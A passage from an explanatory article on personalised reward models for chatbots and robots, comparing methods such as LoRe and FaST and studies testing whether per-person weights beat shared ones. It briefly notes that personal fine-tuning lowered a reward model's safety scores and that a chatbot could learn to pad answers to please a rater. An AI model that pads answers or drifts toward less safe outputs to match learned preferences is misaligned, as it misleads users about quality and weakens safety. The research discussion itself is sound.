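For a 60-second run with one spill, the original features give Ana a reward of −60 − 5 = −65. The learned features are 70 and 1, which give −70 + 5 = −65. Each person's reward is the same under both versions for every run, so no one could tell the versions apart from comparisons.

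Ana now has a positive weight on spills, even though a spill still lowers her reward. One more spill raises the first feature by 10 and the second by 1, for a net change of −5 in her reward. The similarity between Ana's and Ben's weights, on a scale from −1 to 1, falls from 0.99 to −0.97. A researcher who grouped people by their weights could therefore put Ana and Ben in the same group or in opposite groups, depending on which features the network happened to learn.

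LoRe's restriction rules out many of these alternatives, but not all. Suppose everyone's weight on the first of two features is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the second gets the rest. The features could instead be an 80:20 mixture and a 20:80 mixture of the original two. Everyone's weights would still be nonnegative and add up to one, but someone who had given the first feature a weight of 0.2 would now appear to give the first mixture no weight.

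Researchers can avoid the problem by looking at a person's reward function as a whole. They could measure how much the predicted reward changes when a robot spills one more drop and everything else stays the same. This is harder with text, because making an answer longer usually changes its content too.

Naming the learned features afterwards is an unreliable solution. Eldagla and colleagues compared their model's shared reward function with concepts such as confidence and repetition. To locate each concept inside their model, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in that respect. When a second language model wrote pairs from the same instructions, the two versions of each concept were broadly similar for five of the six concepts tested (0.76 to 0.95 on the scale from −1 to 1). For repetition, the similarity was −0.25.

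*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) names the features before fitting the weights. A language model reads a questionnaire with fewer than 100 questions, each with several responses, and proposes 20 features, such as how humorous an answer is. A smaller language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. The person picks a favourite response to each question, and the method uses these choices to fit one weight per feature.

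With named features, a weight on humour always refers to the same thing, so researchers can compare people and check the weights against what people say about themselves. Users can also see which features affect their results and opt out of those they don't want. Learning the weights of eight simulated people took seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while training a full reward model for each of them took 50 minutes on a specialised chip.

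Named features also have drawbacks. If nobody names something that a person cares about, the other weights will reflect it instead, as with the noise of the coffee robot. The language model's humour scores may not match what the person finds funny. And if humorous answers tend to be friendly too, a few dozen choices may not show which of the two qualities the person likes.

FaST names its features and still predicted choices more accurately than full reward models in two simulated tests. In a test with eight simulated people who differed in how much expertise, detail and humour they wanted, it picked the right response out of four 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for full reward models. In a role-playing game with ten simulated characters and three possible actions, the figures were 69.4% and 63.9%. However, GPT-4o both proposed the features and made the simulated people's choices,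 so the features may fit these people better than they would fit real people.

### When a personal model beats a shared one

Each method looks good on some dataset, so *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on the same three datasets. Only one dataset, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), had human raters.

| Dataset | Raters | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% opposed the majority | How often each rater agreed with the majority |
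|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated people | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The methods' accuracies differed by up to 36% where raters strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, nearly all the methods, including the shared model, did about equally well. Personalisation can help only if a shared model predicts a person's feedback less accurately than that person's own consistency allows. The simulated raters were perfectly consistent, unlike real people, so the first two datasets overstate the possible gain.

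Training a separate model for each rater worked well when there was plenty of data. The best method in all three datasets combined personal and shared information, but it was at most 6% more accurate than separate models. It was also worse at capturing minority tastes. For example, one rater in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model failed to predict this rater's choices, a separate model succeeded, and the combined method succeeded only partly.

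One method was trained to learn from small sets of other raters' choices. With 30 to 300 comparisons from each new rater, it came close to the accuracy of a separate model trained on far more data. Using the model of the most similar existing rater was only slightly better than using the shared model, which is another reason to doubt that a few groups are enough.

Personalisation also had side effects. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that could already recognise safe and well-reasoned answers, and trained it further on one rater's choices. The model kept these abilities when the rater came from the TL;DR data. When the rater was simulated, the model became better at predicting that rater's choices, but its scores on standard safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. These tests measured which answers the reward model scored higher, not how a chatbot trained with it would behave,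 but such a chatbot could learn to give less safe answers.

Eldagla and colleagues provide the most direct test on real people, using two collections of comparisons between chatbot responses. Their model splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

w_h = shared weights + personal difference

A penalty keeps the personal differences small unless the data support them, much as partial pooling does. The researchers could then set all the differences to zero and see how much accuracy the model lost.

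Among 200 people who typically made 225 comparisons each, the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, well within chance variation. The model beat an existing reward model by 3 points, but all of that gain came from the shared part. The personal part still didn't help when the penalty was removed, or among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For new people, personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points after five answers and gave no advantage after 50. The second collection, with 1,029 people who had given fewer answers, showed no reliable benefit either.

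The method can find personal preferences when they are strong and simple. For simulated people who often disagreed, it predicted 91% of choices using each person's own weights and 52% using one set for everybody. When the researchers added artificial preferences to the real data, accuracy rose from about 54% to 83%. So the failure on real choices suggests that any personal differences were weaker than these artificial ones, or took a form the model couldn't represent. For example, a person might want short answers about cooking and long ones about history, which a single weight on length would miss. Eldagla and colleagues rightly don't conclude that people all want the same thing.

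### Tastes, habits and noise in one list of weights

Even when personal weights improve predictions, they don't show why people choose differently. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), all experts share one reward function R, and each has a trust coefficient α_h:

reward implied by expert h's choices = α_h × R(x)

The coefficient α_h works like β, and a negative value means that the expert systematically chooses the worse option. But a reward-feature model with a single feature has the same form, w_h × φ(x), and there a negative w_h means that the rater has the opposite taste. Even if one side is mistaken, the coefficients can't show which, because reversing the sign of R and of every α_h leaves all the predictions unchanged.

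With more features, the weights can capture a person's whole rule for giving feedback. Two people might want the same thing from the delivery van, but one judges a clip only by the money earned in it, while the other also considers whether the van ends up in a better position. A reward-feature model could learn two features, the money earned and the improvement in position. The first person would then have weights of 1 and 0, and the second would have weights of 1 and 1. These weights would predict both people's choices well, but the difference between them would reflect how the two people give feedback, not what they want. That difference wouldn't harm an agent that used the rewards for whole trips, because the improvements in position add up to the same total on every route to the destination. Other feedback strategies would change the agent's behavior. For example, someone who picks longer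 answers because they take length as a sign of effort would get a chatbot that pads its answers.

Noise also affects the weights. In a model with unrestricted weights, an erratic person gets smaller ones. LoRe's weights must add up to one, so it may instead represent an erratic person as a mixture of opposite tastes that cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that existing methods of this kind estimate each person's weights as a single point, with no measure of uncertainty. The tastes of someone who has answered five questions can therefore seem as definite as those of someone who has answered 500.

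For many purposes, a good predictor of someone's choices is enough. When Barreto and colleagues used their model to pick the best of up to 40 responses for each simulated person, its picks suited these people better than the shared model's did. But the simulated people had no teaching habits or false beliefs and never made mistakes, so they always chose what they wanted.

Researchers could measure how much of the difference between real people's weights comes from something other than wanting different things. They could give raters the same goal, as Georgiou's team did with Set, and fit a pooled model to their comparisons. If the weights still differed by more than chance, the cause would have to be strategy, belief or a different understanding of the goal. The same raters could then judge by their own standards, and the results would be evidence that they also want different things only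 if their weights varied more than before.
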